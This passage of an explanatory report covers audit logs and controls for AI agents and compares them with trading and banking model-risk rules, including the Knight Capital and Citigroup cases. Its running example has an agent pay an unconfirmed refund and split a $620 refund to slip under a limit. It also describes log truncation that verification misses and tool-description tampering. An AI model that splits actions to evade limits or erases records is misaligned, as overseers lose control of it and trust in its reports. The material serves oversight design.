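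Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining links stay intact. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which verification caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but not deletions from the end of the log. The usual remedy is an external anchor, a copy of the latest hash kept outside the log. The authorisation system for agents described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) has a function that returns this hash so that the operator can store it where it can't be altered. If the bank sent its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, it could secretly remove at most the last hour's entries.

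Entries can also disappear by accident. In one of Shaw's examples, the control software allows a $450 refund, the agent pays it, and the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The chain still passes verification because the loss only made it shorter.

Shaw tested Oathpost, a system that saves each decision before it tells the agent the answer. If it can't save the decision, it gives no answer, and an agent under the strict setting doesn't act. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. No decision that reached a client was missing from the chain of saved decisions. Shaw then set the database to confirm each entry before writing it to disk. Five runs with a crash lost seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed verification.

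Saving first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. Even so, one customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second on Shaw's laptop, or about five million a day, far more than the bank's 10,000 refunds a month. Outages may matter more than speed. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also refuses actions when its control software is down, so one failure there stops every agent that depends on it.

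Even a complete chain of decisions doesn't show which actions the agent took. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions reached the client after its deadline and another 287 requests got no answer, although the chain contained a decision for each. A reviewer who wants to know whether the agent paid a refund also needs the refund ledger. Preserving the entries also doesn't ensure that they contain enough information. Shaw describes Oathpost's entries as holding the input to a tool call, the result of each rule and the policy version. These fields would not distinguish the refund in run A from the one in run B.

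According to Nian and colleagues, Aegis records more, saving each tool call's full arguments and output as well as the policy decision, and it signs and chains the records. A reviewer could therefore find the blank reply in run B. By default, Aegis scans the text of each call for signs of attack, such as hidden instructions or malicious database commands. It wouldn't have blocked the refund, because a request to refund $450 contains no such signs.

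Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Users would hardly notice the delay, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

In *AEGIS*, the original account of these tests, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) explain that all six false alarms (1.2% of the harmless calls) were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. The false alarm rate would therefore depend heavily on how many such queries an agent writes. They measured the delay on a local deployment, so a firm whose control software runs in a distant data centre should expect a longer delay.

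### Letting outsiders check

Oswal and Cadeddu treat deciding in advance and checking what happened as separate needs. Even if every decision comes before the action, a customer who asks whether the software really stopped a payment shouldn't have to take the software owner's word for it. Both needs are among the five "primitives" that Oswal and Cadeddu think a firm must have to govern agents.

| Primitive | Question | What could go wrong at the bank without it |
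|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Does the firm know that this agent exists? | An employee builds a refund agent and never registers it |
| Identity | What is the agent, provably? | An agent logs in as a clerk, and the log attributes its refunds to the clerk |
| Governance | May the agent do this? | An agent pays $620 without approval |
| Attestation | What happened, in a form that others can check? | A customer has only the bank's word for what the log contained |
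| Supply chain | What is the agent made of, and has that changed? | Someone edits the description of the lookup tool, and the agent starts to treat blank replies as confirmation |

The supply-chain example is a reason to record the version of each tool description. A model reads these descriptions when it chooses a tool, so editing one can change an agent's behaviour even if the code and the model stay the same.

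For attestation, Oswal and Cadeddu let customers export the signed records and check them with a separate program, without contacting the vendor's systems. The exported file must also state what period it covers and whether it is complete, because a selection of records can pass verification even when unfavorable ones are missing. Bhadane and colleagues focus instead on keeping the facts behind a decision. A bank would want both, since a verified record is of little use if it omits facts such as the merchant's reply.

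Verification software can fail too. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, one component verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. It treated the absence of errors as a sign that it was working, much as the agent in run B treated a blank reply as an answer. A bank could guard against this by regularly giving its verifier a record with a deliberate error.

Their five-part scheme is a design argument without measured results. The authors work for Aurite AI, which is trying the system in a few private pilots. The system's supply-chain checks don't yet affect whether an action goes ahead. They say simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when the agent's possible actions are few and fixed, it works within one organisation, and no outsider will ever need convincing.

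A firm may want to convince outsiders that it followed its rules without showing them the rules. A tax authority, for example, would help people evade tax if it published how it selects returns for audit. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a solution for automated decisions before language-model agents became common. It relies on *cryptographic commitments*, in which a firm publishes a short code computed from a document. The code reveals nothing about the document, but the firm can't later substitute a different document without being detected.

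The bank could use commitments for its refunds like this:

1. Before it handles any disputes, it publishes a commitment to its refund rule.
2. For each dispute, it publishes one commitment to the inputs and another to the outcome.
3. It adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which demonstrates that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. The proof reveals none of the three.
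4. If a customer sues, a court can order the bank to open the commitments, and can check that the contents match what the bank published.

The zero-knowledge proof is important because, with a commitment alone, the bank could commit to nonsense or refuse to reveal what it committed to. If the bank uses the same commitment to its rule for every customer, outsiders can also confirm that it applied the same rule to everyone.

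Kroll and colleagues call this property *procedural regularity*, and they make clear that it doesn't make the rule a good one. Suppose the bank had committed to the lookup rule, which requires a merchant lookup but not a confirmation. The inputs for run B would be the amount, $450, and the fact that a lookup took place. The outcome would be "permit", and the proof would be valid.

The method also requires a system that others can reproduce and a record of every interaction with its environment as an input. A gateway that compares an amount with a limit can easily meet these requirements. An agent can meet them only if software records everything the agent receives and the model runs reproducibly, which many hosted models don't. For now, a bank could more realistically prove that its gateway followed a secret rule than that its agent's choice followed from the evidence.

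### What limits these records

Storage is the easiest limit to deal with. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record. If each of the bank's 10,000 monthly refunds produced five records of that size, a month's records would take up about 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Long runs need more care. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and each adds 10 kilobytes to the model's input. If the record of each step repeats the whole input so far, the run takes up about 50 megabytes. Storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash reduces that to about 1 megabyte.

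Privacy is harder because the details that explain a refund are often personal. Sharif's hashes don't fully protect them. If a merchant can answer only "delivered" or "not delivered", anybody can compute both hashes and see which one is in the record. A commitment prevents this because nobody can test a guess without the secret key that opens it.

*aiAuthZ* instead stores the full data encrypted and erases it after a set period. The chain still passes verification afterwards because its hashes cover a fingerprint of the data, not the encrypted copy. The bank could then prove that it had allowed the refund but not what the merchant had replied. If it kept a few fields that contain no personal details, such as "timed out", it could still tell run B from run A years later.

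Shaw notes that the EU's AI Act requires firms to keep some logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, though a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to reconcile detailed audit records with laws that require firms to collect as little personal data as possible.

These systems can't record actions that bypass them. Aegis doesn't cover calls made outside the software it monitors, and Bhadane and colleagues exclude direct database edits and unregistered payment routes from their guarantee. Shaw quotes another draft standard, which states that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

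The bank can narrow this gap by giving the payment credentials only to the controlled connector, so that the agent has no other way to pay. Staff can also extend ordinary reconciliation by matching each refund on the card network's statement to a decision record. If a refund has no decision record, either it bypassed the controls or its record was lost. This check works for payments because the card network keeps its own record of them, but there may be no such independent record of an agent reading a customer's file.

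A complete record of what an agent had available doesn't show which part of it led to the decision. In run B, the agent could have acted on the blank reply or on the customer's complaint. The "based_on" entry in the sample record doesn't establish which, because it is the agent's own claim and has the same weaknesses as any stated reasoning.

Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, proposes grading each recorded link between a step and the information behind it. A link is "observed" if the trace shows that the step accessed the information, "declared" if extra logging captured the access, and "inferred" if somebody had to assume it. Even an observed link establishes only access, "not proven reliance". In one collection of runs, the traces didn't show which database reads a later change had used, so Zhao linked each change to all the earlier reads.

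Zhao also tested whether observed links help predict which runs will fail, using six collections of agent runs. Zhao compared the real links with shuffled versions in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but the particular steps were reshuffled. The real links did not predict failure reliably better than the shuffled ones in any collection. The links may still be useful, since the test used only four summary measures and the shuffling couldn't change two of them. But the result suggests caution about treating a detailed map of what an agent read as an explanation of what it did.

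The bank could investigate further by replaying the case with one input changed. If the agent still pays when the blank reply is changed to "delivered", it is probably ignoring the lookup. If it pays after a blank reply but not after a clear error message, the blank text is more likely the problem. Reruns can't prove what caused the original refund, but the bank doesn't need that proof to handle the refund. The record shows that the merchant had confirmed nothing when the agent paid, so the bank can classify the refund as unsupported and ask the merchant again.

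## How trading firms control automated orders

A mistaken share sale is harder to reverse than an unsupported refund. A bank can ask the merchant again and perhaps recover the money, but a trading firm's shares now belong to a stranger, and the sale may have pushed the price down. Trading firms have therefore had good reason to control software that acts by itself, and regulators required them to do so long before AI agents appeared. Much of this software consists of *trading algorithms*, programs that decide some detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size.

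### The rules in force

In the United States, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. The US securities regulator, the SEC, introduced it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to firms that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access. These firms must keep a documented system of controls "reasonably designed" to limit their risks, and the rule leaves much of the design to them.

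The EU's equivalent is more prescriptive. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as Regulatory Technical Standard 6 or RTS 6, sets detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. It has applied since January 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists it as part of UK law in the glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6*.

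In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which explains how ESMA expects national supervisors to apply RTS 6. The briefing isn't binding, but it is more specific than RTS 6 about how limits should work, and it discusses machine learning, which RTS 6 doesn't mention.

### One order, from testing to review

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 100,000 shares worth about $50 each. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the broker's algorithm splits this *parent order* into many small *child orders* and spreads them over the day, selling more when the market is usually busier.

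| Stage | What the broker does | RTS 6 | Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval | Tests the algorithm before it handles any order, and has a designated person authorise it | Articles 5–8 | General duty in subsection (b) |
| Pre-trade limits | Blocks orders with an abnormal price, value or size | Article 15 | Subsection (c)(1) |
| Real-time monitoring | Watches the algorithm's trading for signs of trouble | Article 16 | General duty in subsection (b) |
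| Kill function | Cancels any or all orders that haven't yet traded | Article 12 | General duty in subsection (b) |
| Post-trade checks | Compares its own log with the exchange's, and looks for market manipulation | Articles 13 and 17 | General duty in subsection (b), and regulatory compliance in (c) |
| Annual review | Re-examines the algorithms and the controls | Articles 9 and 10 | Subsection (e) |

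Under RTS 6, the broker must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems and check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, works in stressed markets and communicates properly with the exchange. Before deployment, the broker must also limit how many securities the algorithm may trade, on how many exchanges and in what amounts. For every material change to the software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

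The broker needs pre-trade limits on each order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages it sends to an exchange. It also needs a *throttle*, which switches off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

If the broker caps each child order at $50,000, an order for 500 shares passes but one for 5,000 doesn't. An algorithm stuck in a loop could still keep sending 500-share orders, and each would pass. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well, and to keep a running total of the child orders so that the algorithm can't sell more than 100,000 shares altogether. RTS 6 requires firms to count orders toward their limits as soon as they send them, which avoids the loophole in AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers.

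In trading, a *hard block* is a limit that traders can't override, and a *soft block* gives a warning that they can dismiss. ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks. It also says that traders shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces, as the bank's agent did when it replaced a $620 refund with two smaller ones. A broker may still submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, and the authorisation covers only that trade.

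The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. According to ESMA, neither the head of the trading desk nor an IT team that lacks the power to challenge a trader counts as independent.

The broker must have a kill function that can cancel its outstanding orders immediately. To cancel only some of them, the broker has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The kill function can't reverse sales the algorithm has already made.

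After a trade, the broker reconciles its log with the exchange's records, in real time if the exchange supplies them that way. A separate surveillance system looks for possible manipulation and must produce its alerts by the next trading day.

In an annual review, risk staff write a validation report, internal auditors examine it and senior managers approve it. The broker also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. In the United States, the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the Market Access Rule. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, states on its *Market Access Rule* page that this certificate is based on periodic testing.

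### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in its order router, the program that sent child orders to exchanges. It left the code on the servers.
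2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
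5. When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The defective code handled only 212 customer orders, but these produced trades in 397 million shares, at an average of almost 1,500 trades a second. At that rate, an alert at the five-second limit that RTS 6 now sets would have come after about 7,400 trades.

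Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

Most of Knight's limits applied before an order reached the router. The customer orders were fine, but the fault arose inside the router, where Knight had no adequate check. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, although another part of its software had recorded the customer orders as complete. Knight did have a price cap, but it didn't apply to these orders because they were meant for the opening auction and had arrived before the market opened.

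The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from.

Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made things worse because Power Peg began to run on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system.

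By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The SEC thought a simple second check of the deployment could have prevented all this, and it was probably right. But that check would have caught only this mistake, while a limit at the router's exit would have contained many others as well. Knight had a chance to learn this in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could also send bad orders.

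Knight's reviews had a similar weakness. Compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified in writing that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, although the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was accidental.

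### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares in a basket of 349 European companies. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a stock index. The trader typed the value into the units field and created an order for $444 billion. If the trader entered 58 million units, each was worth about $7,650.

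The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading company explains what happened to that sum.

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered, 08:56 | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading system | About $7 billion, in seven orders | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion, in 242 orders | About $26 billion |
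| Trader cancels the order, 09:10 | Everything not yet sold | $1.4 billion already sold |

The order-entry system displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. The system allowed the trader to dismiss all the soft warnings without scrolling down, and the trader did so. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window, which showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

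Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. It did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each company's shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so many of the orders were under the limit. The average order in the basket the trader had meant to enter was about $166,000, so it could have been 12,000 times too large and still passed. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million.

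It had also raised a limit in the trading system when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, and hadn't reviewed whether the new level was still effective. This resembles the authority creep that Joshi and colleagues describe in AI agents.

Monitoring had little effect. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts. A second group received only eight alerts because its software filtered out the others. That group sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order. After a smaller incident in 2018, Citigroup's review had recommended ranking alerts by order size, because staff were working through them one by one regardless of size.

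The trading system limited the damage by suspending most of the remaining value and spreading the sales over the day, so only a small part of the order had reached the market after 14 minutes. Even so, an index of continental European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

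The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order from one to the next. Tests that followed an order through every system could also have helped Knight, whose checks were concentrated upstream of the router that failed. An AI agent that calls several tools could have the same problem if a firm tests each tool but never a whole run.

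### How firms perform in practice

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) shows ordinary practice better than enforcement cases do, because regulators choose those cases for their failures. It checked whether ten firms of various sizes that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6.

The firms did fairly well on the controls that stop orders. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many applied them at an internal gateway, so an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, and some started with small pilot trades. Most firms kept a complete inventory of their algorithms. The best inventories described how each algorithm was meant to behave and named its owner and the people allowed to operate it.

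The FCA found more weaknesses in how firms understood and documented their controls. At some firms, nobody was clearly responsible for particular limits, or compliance staff didn't know enough about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Some firms that bought algorithms knew little about how the suppliers had developed them. Some firms tested against too narrow a range of market conditions. At others, a few people had to investigate many alerts about possible manipulation.

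Several of these findings concern the definition of a *material change*, which determines when a firm must retest an algorithm. Some firms had never written one down. Others did more than most and looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. This check is valuable because a misclassified change can skip a firm's tests, however good they are. Knight's decision to move the counter in 2005 would be a good example of such a change.

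The FCA based its review on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. The review is therefore better evidence of what controls the firms had than of how often those controls failed, and it gives no error rates. It also did not cover the trading desks of large banks such as Citigroup. The FCA gave feedback to all ten firms. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) states that it required formal attestations from two of them.

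### What an order record contains

RTS 6 sets detailed record-keeping requirements for firms that engage in high-frequency trading, which involves sending very large numbers of orders at great speed. These firms must record each order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. One list of 28 fields covers the original decision or the client's instruction, and another of 35 covers the order as sent and what happened to it. Other firms have more general duties to keep order records.

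If the invented broker kept these records, those for one child order would include the following.

| Field | Entry for the pension fund's order |
|---|---|
| Client | The fund's identification code |
| Investment decision within the firm | Blank, because the fund decided to sell |
| Execution within the firm | The code of the algorithm responsible |
| Instrument, direction and quantity | The company's shares, sell, 400 |
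| Price limit | $49.90 |
| Times | Submission and the exchange's response, in a format that allows microseconds |
| Events | New order, then filled |

There are two fields for naming an algorithm because one program may decide what to buy or sell and another may decide how to execute the trade. If the broker's own software had decided to sell the shares, its identifying code would go in the investment decision field. When several people or programs share in the execution, the firm determines which was primarily responsible and enters only that one.

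The execution field applies only to orders that trade, so an order that an algorithm sends and then cancels may have no entry there. This matters because some forms of manipulation rely on cancelled orders. The kill function partly makes up for this, since a firm must be able to identify the algorithm behind every order it has sent, whether or not the order traded.

From April 2028, the transaction reports that firms send to the UK's FCA will have 52 fields instead of 65, according to HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR Update* (2026). Those reports are separate from the order records in RTS 6, but RTS 6 relies on the current reporting rules for how to fill in an algorithm's code, so the UK will probably have to update that reference.

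The lists have no fields for the market prices the algorithm received, its forecasts, its settings, the version of its code, or any warnings. Such a record of Citigroup's order could identify the trader and the algorithm, but it could not show that the trader had dismissed 646 warnings. If an algorithm evaluates a possible sale and waits, it sends no order, so there is nothing to record.

RTS 6 requires surveillance systems that can replay past orders and transactions. A reviewer can then see what the algorithm did in the market, second by second, though the replay may not reveal why it did it.

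### Reconstructing a decision from a thin record

These omissions matter less than they would for an AI agent, because somebody can usually work out the missing part. A fixed program's decision d depends on its code c, its settings θ and the inputs x that it has received so far:

d = f(c, θ, x)

A reviewer who has all three can run the program again and get the same d. The firm can store them separately from the order record, and much of the information already exists.

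Suppose the broker's algorithm sent an order for 400 shares at 10:30, and the fund wants to know why. The reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. The order record gives the algorithm's code name and the time.
2. The log of software changes, which RTS 6 requires, identifies the version in use at that time. In this version, the algorithm sells whatever it needs to catch up with its schedule, up to 500 shares at once.
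3. The settings include a table of how trading is usually spread over the day. It puts 20% of the day's volume before 10:30, so the algorithm should have sold 20,000 shares by then.
4. The trade records show that it had sold 19,600.
5. The shortfall was 400 shares, so the program sent an order for 400.

Nobody had to record the algorithm's reasons, because the code contains them. Similarly, once SEC investigators knew which code was on Knight's eighth server, what the flag did and which orders had arrived, they could explain 4 million trades without explaining each one separately.

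The Knight case also shows how a reconstruction can go wrong. A change log might have recorded that the firm deployed the new code in July 2012. A reviewer who trusted it would have rerun the new code for the eighth server, which didn't have it, and found no fault. The log has to record what was running on each machine. Programs can also depend on random numbers or the exact order in which messages arrived, so a firm that wants exact reconstruction has to keep those too.

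The thin record is less adequate when the algorithm uses machine learning. Suppose the broker replaces the fixed table with a model that forecasts trading volume and learns from new data every night. The rule for sending orders stays the same, but the forecast now depends on the model's learned numbers, called parameters. On Tuesday the model forecasts 20% of the volume by 10:30, and the algorithm sends its order for 400 shares. Monday's version would have forecast 19%, for a target of 19,000 shares. The algorithm would then have been ahead of schedule and sent nothing. Because the code is identical on both days, a reviewer who has only the code, or the wrong night's parameters, can't explain the order.

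The firm can solve this problem by saving a copy of the model after each update, along with its input data. Given the same inputs and suitable software, a saved model can be as repeatable as a fixed program. But firms may not treat each nightly update as a change worth recording. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests whenever they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If each update shifted the forecast by a tenth of a percentage point in the same direction, the target for 10:30 would move by 2,000 shares in 20 trading days.

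A reviewer can also explain less by repeating a learned decision than by repeating a coded one. The reviewer can confirm that Tuesday's model forecast 20%, but may find no readable rule behind the figure. Rerunning the model with one input changed, as the bank could do with a refund, would help, but it takes more work than reading a line in a table, and changing one input at a time may miss interactions between them.

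The gap is widest when the learned part is outside the trading algorithm. ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce *signals*, such as a prediction that a share will fall, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human involvement. A reviewer may be able to reconstruct the conventional part exactly and find that it sold because of the signal. But if a language model generated the signal from the morning's news, its output may not be repeatable, and the order record has no field for the text it was given.

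ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and to take account of unpredictable signals when they set their limits. But it notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading systems as high-risk, so the Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to them.

For many trades, a firm with good limits doesn't need to explain each signal. A price collar works equally well on an order that nobody understands, and the broker can cap its losses without knowing why a model generated a sell order. Limits are less satisfactory when a regulator suspects manipulation, for instance because an algorithm repeatedly placed large orders and cancelled them before they could trade. Investigators can search a fixed program for the instruction that produced the pattern, but a learned strategy might have arrived at it because it was profitable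 in the training data, with no such instruction in the code. The firm's inventory would describe what its developers intended the algorithm to do, which could be quite different from what it had learned.

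## How lenders and banks control decisions made by models

An American lender that refuses somebody credit has to give reasons, so lenders need to know a good deal about how their models behave. A trading firm, by contrast, can cap its losses from an order that nobody understands. Many lenders use a *scorecard*, which awards points for facts such as how often an applicant has paid late, and approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. *Model risk management* is the set of controls that banks apply to scorecards and other models, such as those that price loans or estimate losses.

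### The life of a model

These controls follow a model from its development to its withdrawal. The stages might look like this for an invented bank's car-loan scorecard.

| Stage | What the bank does | For the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists each model in development or use, with enough detail to judge its risks | Records its owner, purpose and data |
| Independent validation | Has qualified people test the model, normally before its first use | Tests it on past loans that its developers didn't use |
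| Challenge | Gives critics the power to change or reject the model | Holds back the launch until the developers fix a fault |
| Limits on use | Restricts the model to purposes it suits | Bars staff from using it for mortgages |
| Monitoring | Checks whether it still performs as conditions change | Compares predicted defaults with actual ones each quarter |
| Retirement | Withdraws a model that adjustment can't fix | Switches to a new scorecard and updates the inventory |

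The current American version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. Under the guidance, a bank puts the most effort into models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. The bank also considers its models together, because two that rely on the same faulty data can go wrong at the same time.

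Validators examine a model's design and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose the scorecard predicts that 4% of a group of 1,000 borrowers will default, but 70 default instead of 40. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 30. A recession might, because it makes many borrowers default together. The bank would have to work out whether a recession or a faulty scorecard caused the gap before it adjusted the points.

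This comparison is much less useful for refusals. The bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. If the scorecard wrongly rejects nearly all taxi drivers, the bank will have few repayment records from taxi drivers that could reveal the mistake.

The guidance calls criticism of a model *effective challenge*. The critics need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Without that standing, a validator could find a serious fault and still be unable to delay the launch.

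Limits on use matter because a model that is sound for one purpose can do harm when used for another. A scorecard that predicts car-loan defaults very well may still be a poor guide to mortgages. If a bank urgently needs a model that hasn't been validated, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely in the meantime. A vendor's model is harder to validate because the vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank is still expected to understand the model's design and check its results.

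### Which guidance is in force

American banks followed a 2011 guidance document on model risk, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, until new guidance replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents that the agencies rescinded that day, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

The new guidance keeps the stages of the cycle but is less demanding. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing depend on the model. It also gives more weight to the rigour of a validation than to the validators' position in the organisation. Its definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The invented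 bank's $500 refund limit would therefore not count as a model.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

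A footnote to the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance still covers ordinary machine-learning models. In April the agencies also announced plans to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order a month earlier, and it mostly means what people used to call AI. Under the framework, risk depends more on what could go wrong and how much power the system has than on how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory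 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks but gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask.

The British equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarises the statement's five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

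| | US revised guidance | UK SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | April 2026 | May 2024 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have approval to calculate regulatory capital with their own models |
| Force | No enforceable standards | A supervisory expectation that the regulator actively applies |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | No explicit treatment of all their risks, but regulators say that existing frameworks apply |

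A British bank will therefore find it harder to argue that model risk rules don't apply to its agents, but it has to work out for itself what validating an agent involves. In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority and 21 firms discussed the practical difficulties of applying SS1/23 to AI.

### Separation of duties and financial reporting

Validation by somebody other than the developer is an example of *separation of duties*, in which one person prepares something and another approves it. GAO's standards recommend that different people authorise, record and review a transaction and handle the money, so that nobody controls all of it. At a bank, one employee might prepare a loan, a second approve it and a third release the funds, so an employee who wanted to lend money to an invented customer would need accomplices.

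Separation also catches honest mistakes. If two people would each miss one faulty loan in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. But their mistakes often aren't independent, and a second signature adds much less when the approver sees only what the preparer passed on. The junior underwriter who approved a property insurance application from an agent's summary couldn't have noticed two exceptions that the summary had left out.

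Public companies in the United States have to document and test controls like these when they affect the accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion.

Managers need to judge the controls against a recognised framework, and most American companies use COSO's. It has five components: the control environment (the culture and lines of authority that managers establish), risk assessment, control activities (such as approvals), information and communication, and monitoring. A weakness in one can undermine the rest. For example, an approval step does little good if staff know the chief executive punishes anyone who withholds approval.

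For the risk that the accounts include a loan nobody approved, the work might go as follows:

1. The bank documents the control. The payment system releases funds only after a second employee approves the loan, and it stores the approver's name and the time.
2. A tester follows one loan from the application to the ledger, to confirm that the process works as documented.
3. The tester asks whether the control would prevent the error if everyone followed it. It wouldn't if employees could approve their own loans.
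4. The tester picks a sample of loans and checks that a different employee approved each one before the bank paid out.
5. Managers judge how serious any failures are. The worst category is a *material weakness*, which means a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or catch a significant error in the accounts in time. If managers find even one, they can't report that the controls are effective.

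Auditors can often test a fully automated control far less than a manual one, sometimes only once. This depends on the software behaving the same way every time, so that a program that blocks one unapproved loan should block the next. Auditors also need evidence that nobody can change the program without authorisation.

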